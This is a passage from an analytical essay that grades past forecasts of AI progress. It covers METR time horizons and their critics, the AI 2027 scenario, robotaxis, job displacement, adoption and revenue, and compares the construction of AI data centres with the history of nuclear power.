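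In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that by early 2026 horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies are already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts.

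The slowdown had not happened by late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of a public model was up to 27 hours. Both estimates are based on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Extending the seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the actual figure. Using only the most recent models, with a doubling time of four months, would have given 32 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the choice of starting year for the extrapolation changed the forecast by more than a factor of four. Todd says he made the mistake in early 2025 of often forecasting something halfway between the two trends, because he could not tell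 whether the faster one since 2024 would last. Most members of the expert panel expected the 80% horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, and models reached that in April.

### Criticisms of the time horizon

Some critics doubt METR's time horizons because the human times behind them come from small samples, and METR had to estimate times for tasks that nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An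 error that grows with task length could make the slope wrong, for instance if METR hired stronger people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so estimates of time horizons near or above that length depended on very few tasks. METR responded by building longer tasks, which the November results include.

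A more serious objection is that the tasks cover only some kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people share the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the workforce, when it measures software tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have therefore trained models hardest. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

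METR's results support this objection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that models will complete month-long programming tasks could therefore come true well before models can decide which month-long project is worth doing.

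*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. Naam estimates METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. At 80% success, his estimates are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured for the same models on its own research work, and 41 times Google's figure. For the best models from any company in September 2026, he estimates 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. The two smaller ratios are fairer because they compare the same models, but they are still very large.

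Naam discusses several objections, including that some tasks people give to AI at work are impossible. This matters a great deal at an 80% threshold, because if a fifth of requests fail due to missing files, unclear instructions or wrong assumptions, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any length. The gap between real work and benchmarks is smaller at lower success rates. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The November result suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Performance on real work is therefore far behind performance on benchmarks, but it is improving quickly too.

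Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, on which each extra unit always means the same improvement. If one model's time horizon rises from one hour to two and another's rises from ten hours to twenty, the first has not necessarily improved as much as the second, or half as much, or by any definite proportion. Forecasts of the horizon can still be scored, since METR can report whether it reached 27 hours. But the lack of a true scale weakens the comparison with nuclear power, where half as many gigawatts means half as much capacity.

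The lack of a natural scale also makes it hard to say what the trend leads to. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would, so they added two other methods to their forecasting model.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis went further and called it misguided to use the graph to predict future AI at all. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of METR's researchers has defended the central findings against such critics. So far, extrapolations of the trend have predicted later points on the graph well, and their errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. The critics have a stronger case against using the trend to predict anything else.

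### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of very fast progress, is a scenario in which AI companies automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The nuclear agencies similarly defend their projections by saying that they are not predictions. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors also published many dated, numerical predictions and then graded them.

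*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, ten months of actual progress equals six and a half months of progress in the scenario. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd gives a range of 70 to 90%.

The grade depends on how one averages. The mean of the individual predictions in February was 75% and the median was 84%, but the forecasters preferred to average by category, which gave a lower grade. SWE-bench Verified was one of the clear misses. They predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%. On METR's 80% horizon, progress was at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which a strict grader would use, but at 104% of the pace in their underlying model. The two figures differ because the graph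 contained an error.

One part of the verdict changed in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They calculated that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that result less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that it is several months ahead.

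This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. At the lower end of METR's range, the lead would also be much smaller or disappear. The scenario is probably somewhat too fast on measured performance, and possibly too slow on how much AI contributes to its own development.

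Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecasts in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, he and his colleagues all thought that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The nuclear forecasters of the early 1970s revised in only one direction, and never far enough. Revisions in both directions are a better sign, though they also show how much these forecasts depend on the latest few months of data.

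### Which forecasters came closest?

Todd ranks the groups by their forecasting record over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well if they had taken company leaders' six-month predictions and expected them to come true in six to eighteen months.

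AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Of the prominent public predictions it tracks, five had been settled by September, and only one had come true, the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that it would write 90% of code that year. The other two failed predictions were about jobs. But the site selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and counts a forecast that comes true a year late as wrong, so the two assessments are compatible. Company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, as the nuclear agencies did, and their dates deserve some correction, but outsiders who ignored those dates altogether made larger errors.

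It is less clear that expertise in AI helps. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions scored so far in the 2022 tournament. The experts did better on the AI questions, but both groups gave low probabilities to what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the record is little help in choosing whose long-range forecasts to trust.

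Simple extrapolation did better than most people. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that just continued the existing trend, and the group's median forecast did not clearly beat it either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would reason in written notes and then become agents, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. People who extrapolated trends also predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) thinks this has happened, based mainly on what the founders of forecasting companies told him about their profits on prediction markets.

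Extrapolation also worked well for electricity demand until the trend broke in the 1970s, and forecasters were slow to notice. AI forecasters would probably notice a break sooner, since new models come out every few months and anyone can test them. That helps with forecasts for the next year or two, which make up most of the modern record of AI forecasting. Very few forecasts made ten or more years ahead have come due. Those from the 1960s were much too optimistic, and the surveys that put AI solving a Millennium Prize problem at around 2050 were much too pessimistic.

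## How have forecasts of AI use and economic effect turned out?

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI models would be able to do, but their record on how people would use the models is mixed. Predictions that AI would take over a whole occupation have usually been years too early, while forecasts of AI companies' sales have often been too low.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest record of dated promises of any use of AI. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces twenty predictions about them that executives made around 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

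Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla were among the most extreme. In April 2019 he said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. By November 2026 its cars were carrying passengers without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. They had driven a little over 3 million miles unsupervised by October, about a tenth of what its rival Waymo drove in California alone in three months.

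In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in every year from 2020 to 2023 he expected some version of it by the end of that year. He repeatedly postponed the date, whereas the nuclear agencies of the 1970s kept their target years and lowered the capacity they forecast for them. In both cases, an outsider could have noticed that the revisions all went in one direction.

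Brooks, a roboticist who has graded his own forecasts every year since 2018, was instead too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He does not fully count it, because the cars can get help from remote staff and reportedly do so every few miles.

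Data from California's regulator suggest that Waymo's taxis need help much less often. The company reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 200 miles and every 25 rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The count may leave out advice that staff give to a moving car. Waymo also pays people about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. But a taxi that needs help this rarely still saves most of a driver's labour. Brooks's forecast was about eight years too pessimistic if it is judged by economic effect.

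A low average rate of human assistance can hide a serious risk that many cars will need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked intersections.

Waymo's ride service is growing fast from a small base. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million, and operated in 15 US cities by late October 2026. In February it served six metropolitan areas and said that new funding would help it enter more than twenty additional cities during the year. It will probably miss that target by about half. Waymo opened the service to everyone in three of the 15 cities only on October 14 (*From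 the road*, Waymo, 2026).

Brooks also predicted that robotaxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. In January he thought Waymo would at most double its five cities during 2026, and would then have to quintuple them in 2027 to reach 50. Waymo has already tripled them to 15, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold in 2027. He is still likely to be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

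It is unclear whether Waymo can cover its costs. In September it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, 50% more than a year earlier, but its total for the quarter was 3% lower than in the previous quarter. A pause of more than two months in freeway driving probably contributed to the drop. Its cars travelled 48% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41% a quarter earlier. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million.

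### Radiologists, programmers and office workers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have ended, and hospitals still employ many radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, although its radiology department used AI widely. Hinton told the paper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

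In his explanation, Hinton concedes that he forecast what software could do on one task and drew a conclusion about a profession. Even if software reads a scan as well as a specialist does, the specialist also decides which scans to order, talks to other doctors and patients, and signs the report.

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quoted the head of Microsoft as saying that AI wrote 30% of the code there. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's forecast was early for them, and it is still not true of the software industry as a whole. A tracker that marked his prediction as failed was right about the deadline, but someone who dismissed the prediction altogether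 would have made a larger mistake.

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. The five-year period ends in May 2030, so the forecast is still open. Some evidence of an effect on young workers has already appeared. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from a large American payroll processor and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The analysis adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms, but payroll records cannot show why a manager decided not to hire someone. The 13% relative decline is also much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs that Amodei said was possible.

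### Why a capable model may have little effect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that such delays are normal. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people or firms adopt them, and use then spreads through society as organisations, habits and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models need not cause a sudden change in the economy. They expect the large effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

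Reliability is one obstacle. If an AI agent has an independent 95% chance of completing each step of a 20-step job, it finishes the whole job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. A model that looks nearly perfect on single steps may therefore still need someone to check all its work. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "capability-reliability gap" and add that companies cannot close it quickly where errors have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades because they could not let the cars learn by crashing, whereas a game-playing program can learn from millions of lost games in hours.

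Products also have to work in the places that buy them. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, and each organisation may have to work out for itself how to make AI useful.

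The largest gains usually require people to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric motors had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

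Someone must also be responsible for mistakes. A hospital that replaces a radiologist with AI takes on the liability for every missed tumour, and it may decide that paying the radiologist costs less. So far doctors have mostly added AI to their own work, so they remain responsible and the savings are limited.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. The sepsis tool needed a hospital's management to buy it, connect it to other systems and train the staff, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Its essay cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

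These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 76% apparently comes from a survey of doctors who already used language models, so it doesn't show what share of all doctors use them. In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that found most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

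The AI Futures Project's better argument is that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have few regulators and know the technology well, so they can use a new model in their own research immediately. METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before is consistent with this. Governments may also move faster than expected. In *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department signs major contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but the department actually signed contracts worth $800 million in the summer of 2025.

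The group also disputes that learning from the real world must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades because present AI learns inefficiently, rather than because of a permanent limit. This could turn out to be true, but it is another forecast of what AI will be able to do, and it does not show that institutions would change as quickly as the models did.

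The two sides are partly forecasting different things. Slow adoption in hospitals and small firms would hold back national productivity even if one company completely automated its research. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual impact would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the evidence better as a forecast of economic output in the next few years, but it is much less reassuring about what a few aggressive users could do.

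Their own predictions are hard to score. They said the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025", without saying what would count as a difference. They also predicted, more specifically, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If Alexander is right that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters, that prediction has already failed. But it was about capability, and they say their economic argument would hold even if models improved rapidly.

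### How much people used AI in 2026

Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In that figure, a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank, and one occasional user can be enough for a firm to count. When Gallup surveyed employees in the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

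Even daily use of AI can have only a modest economic effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in those hours. Similarly, if Gallup's 16% each used AI for one hour of an eight-hour day, AI would assist 2% of working hours, and saving a quarter of that time would free 0.5% of all labour. The hour a day is only an illustration, and an agent that works unattended could save far more than a quarter of the time.

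Time spent is also an imperfect measure of importance. The AI Futures Project points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could settle a country's tariff policy in one conversation with a chatbot. But if AI were already transforming most businesses, its effects should at least be visible in their profits.

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit, the same share as before. Even a small effect counted, and respondents had to judge it themselves, which is difficult when much else changes at the same time. Gains could still have grown at companies that already had some, but the unchanged share is hard to reconcile with benefits spreading quickly from one company to the next.

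In programming, some of the gains from AI disappear between writing code and releasing software. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A standard formula shows how this can happen. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, total output rises by a factor of

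1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*]

An increase of 180% in coding means that *k* is 2.8. Releases then rise by 30% if coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test the code and fix it. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the top of a range and more code is not necessarily more useful code. The 56% limit also rises as AI takes over the other tasks, which it has begun to do.

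### A billion users

Access to AI has spread very fast. In October 2026, Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, announced that the company's Gemini app alone had reached a billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). ChatGPT, which started the chatbot boom, had come out less than four years earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 against reading too much into such numbers. Their follow-up criticises a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Those two had reasons to grow more slowly at first, since a social network is of little use until one's friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, and by their account ChatGPT needed another year to reach 200 million. They write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can give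 millions of people a new capability overnight without changing what they do. Nearly a year after models that reason at length before answering became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day.

Their criticism of the chart is sound, but growth continued beyond the curious early users. A billion people would not have installed an app that most of them found useless. Pichai's figure is weak evidence about work, however, because it does not distinguish someone who asks for a recipe once a month from someone who uses AI all day. It is compatible with Gallup's 16%, and a forecaster could have greatly underestimated Pichai's figure while greatly overestimating Gallup's.

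### Revenue and chip sales

Recent forecasts of customer spending on AI have been too low, even when they came from companies with a reason to exaggerate. In December 2022 Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue in 2024. Its revenue that year was about $3.7 billion. In June 2023 Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, expected the world market for data-centre AI chips to exceed $150 billion in 2027. AMD's competitor Nvidia alone sold more than that in data-centre products in the year to January 2026.

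Cloud computing sales are further evidence of this. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, 103% more than a year before. Xinhua attributes the growth to strong demand for AI from businesses. Alphabet's capital spending in the same quarter more than doubled to $51.4 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure.

During an earlier AI boom, IBM made the opposite error and was too optimistic. According to The Wall Street Journal, IBM's head, Ginni Rometty, hoped in 2013 that its Watson system would bring in $10 billion a year within a decade. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022, after years of disappointing results. Watson was famous for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but hospitals found it hard to use for other tasks.

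Chip sales are also a poor measure of final use. Companies that buy chips expect paying customers later, much as utilities in the early 1970s ordered reactors for demand they expected in the 1980s. Worldwide reactor orders peaked between 1972 and 1974, just before the market collapsed, so a forecaster who counted only orders would have thought in 1974 that the optimists were right.

### Which forecasts ran high and which ran low

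Forecasts that AI would replace the person doing a job have been too early. The executives of 2017 and Hinton were off by at least several years, and nobody can yet measure the largest error. To replace a worker fully, AI has to handle rare cases as well as common ones, and everyone who could stop the change has to accept it. Forecasters who start from an impressive demonstration usually underestimate how long this takes.

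Forecasts of users and sales have been too low since 2022. A person can install an app in a minute, and a company can buy AI services without first reorganising. Few other people need to agree to these decisions, and buyers can easily reverse them if the product disappoints. Robotaxis arrived many years later than enthusiasts forecast and several years earlier than a prominent sceptic forecast.

This sorting relies on well-known examples, which people remember because they were badly wrong or strikingly right. Tournaments asked large groups the same questions about AI capability, but there is no equally good collection of deployment forecasts. The Metaculus analysis published by Open Philanthropy is a partial exception. It found that forecasts of economic indicators were somewhat too high, which fits the pattern here.

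It is too early to judge the most important forecasts. Very few dated, numerical forecasts of AI's effect on national productivity or unemployment have come due. The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor forecast have barely started, and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. The recent forecasts of AI revenue and chip sales cover only a few years, all during a boom. They are the closest AI equivalent of the nuclear projections, which were forecasts of how much equipment the world would buy. The earliest American nuclear forecast that Goodman and Krymm listed was too low, like the recent AI forecasts, but all the later ones were too high.

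## How much construction does AI need?

AI needs a great deal of construction, so the nuclear record is relevant even though AI is software. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, five of them now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. But a data centre takes far less time to build than a reactor, and companies can improve their models without building anything.

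### Copying, serving and training a model

A trained model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a utility that wants a second reactor has to pay to build it. A capability forecast can therefore come true with very little construction. For example, a forecast that AI will be able to prove a famous theorem comes true when one company trains a model that can do it, even if the company can afford to run the model for only a few customers.

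Serving a model to many people is different, because every answer uses chip time and electricity. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres consume today. Generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. If each of those searches became an agent task that used a thousand times as much energy, the total could approach 4,000 TWh, about eight times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. A billion people can have a chatbot without much new construction, but giving them all agents that work all day would require much more.

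Better software and chips reduce these numbers quickly. Energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was also falling, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the benchmark. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If energy per task fell tenfold, they did roughly fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of the 2024 kind. This figure is rough because the same data centres also train models, but it suggests that demand has so far grown faster than efficiency.

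Training better models is the third use of data centres, and it needs less construction than many people assume. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated their training compute.

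Kaplan still thinks compute, the computing power available to a company, may be the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the figure for a released model normally leaves out earlier experiments, and researchers need a lot of compute to find out which of their ideas work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, in which progress in software is proportional to

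(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI models as well as people. If AI made labour ten times more plentiful and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If a chip shortage left a company with half the compute it had planned on, progress would be 27% slower. The exponents are assumptions that Tadepalli takes from another researcher's model, but he says his conclusion does not depend on this equation. He concludes that AI itself caused less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up, rather than the 80% that METR guessed, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute.

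Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute because many improvements help only large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by four. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress would then disappear if companies stopped building larger data centres. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, before the size of their training runs has changed much.

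### A country with electricity but few chips

China has abundant electricity, but American export controls limit the chips it can buy and make. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The paper estimates from the number of cooling units visible in satellite images that four buildings can supply their computers with 286 megawatts. It also uses Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the chips in operation have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity.

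China's shortage is in chips rather than buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 GW in the United States, so China has over 40% as much. The gap in computing power is far wider. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

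Even so, Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier in developing models, and say that one Chinese chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million users a month. Kaplan's figure makes this less surprising. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, the chips at Horinger could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, so it's hard to tell from their models how much a shortage hurts. But the example suggests that a country can come close to the best models with a small fraction of the hardware, though it would probably have much more trouble running millions of agents.

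So a shortfall in construction would slow research somewhat, and capability forecasts would come true later. But a forecast that AI agents will do a large share of office work requires enough chips and power to run them. If too little were built, better algorithms would have to make up the whole shortfall.

### Data centres and reactors compared

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Reactors take ten to fifteen years from initial planning, according to Pendleton and Schuessler's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The table adds the historical averages and the American learning rate from the nuclear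 record.

| | Large reactor | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Unit size | About 1 GW of supply | Up to 1 GW or more of demand, in several buildings |
| Cost per GW | About $16 billion (Vogtle, Georgia) | About $44 billion, including $30 billion of computing equipment |
| Lead time | 10–15 years including planning; construction alone averaged 6 years in France and 9 in the United States | Under 2 years from empty land to first operation |
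| Learning rate | −115% in the United States | No established figure for buildings; energy per AI task falls at least tenfold a year |
| Use of a part-finished project | None | Finished buildings can open while work continues on others |
| Working life | 40 years or more | A few years for chips, much longer for buildings |

Even without its computers, a data centre costs almost as much per gigawatt as Vogtle, the most recent American nuclear project and a notoriously expensive one. Vogtle cost about $35 billion for two reactors that total 2.2 GW. Pendleton and Schuessler say it ran more than $30 billion over budget, but that is closer to its total cost. The original estimate was about $14 billion, so the overrun was around $20 billion.

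The lead times in the table are not quite comparable, though correcting for this would not close the gap with reactors. Epoch AI counts from when a company begins to clear land, which leaves out any earlier wait for permits or a grid connection. It also studies the largest American sites, whose owners can pay to build faster. Its dates could be off by some months because it usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless power or cooling is not ready by then.

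Fast construction keeps interest costs low. By the formula used earlier for reactors, interest at 10% adds about 10% to the cost of a two-year project and 58% to the cost of a nine-year one. Fast construction also lets an AI company, unlike the utilities of the bandwagon market, open one building and see whether customers pay for it before deciding on the next. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Fairwater, a Microsoft site, would start operating in March 2026, eighteen months before the whole site was complete, so Microsoft could have stopped halfway and still had a working data centre.

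Delays late in construction are expensive, however. Suppose computing equipment loses its value evenly over five years and the interest rate is 10%. A finished 1 GW data centre that waits a year for electricity then loses $6 billion in equipment value and costs its owner another $4.4 billion in interest. Companies can reduce the loss by installing the chips last, but they cannot avoid it if the power company gives them the wrong date.

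The short life of chips also makes AI more vulnerable than nuclear power to a collapse in investment. Nuclear capacity kept growing for years after orders collapsed, because utilities finished the reactors they had started and kept the old ones running. If companies stopped buying AI chips, their computing capacity would be out of date within a few years. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive has suggested that customers retire chips less than two years old and use the electricity for newer ones. He has a financial interest in selling new chips, but their greater efficiency gives customers a real reason to consider his suggestion.

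Such a collapse is possible because the technology companies can no longer pay for all this construction from their own funds. Pendleton and Schuessler report that Amazon issued $53 billion of bonds in March 2026 and Oracle $25 billion in February. The IEA warns that the pace of construction will depend on what investors expect to earn, just as utilities in the 1970s depended on lenders. AI construction differs from nuclear construction in how much is left unfinished when the money runs out.

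### Shortages

Late suppliers can still delay data centres. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA reported that supply chains for energy and chips had tightened over the past year. It expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. It also listed gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks, on a timeline of up to six years.

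To avoid waiting for the grid, some American developers plan to generate electricity on site from natural gas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that gas power is fairly cheap, available around the clock and quick to build. But orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and Lovins wrote that year that manufacturers were sold out for more than six years. Data centres that rely on their own plants also need spare generators, and the IEA estimates that they have to build 30 to 70% more capacity than they use. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of these on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building.

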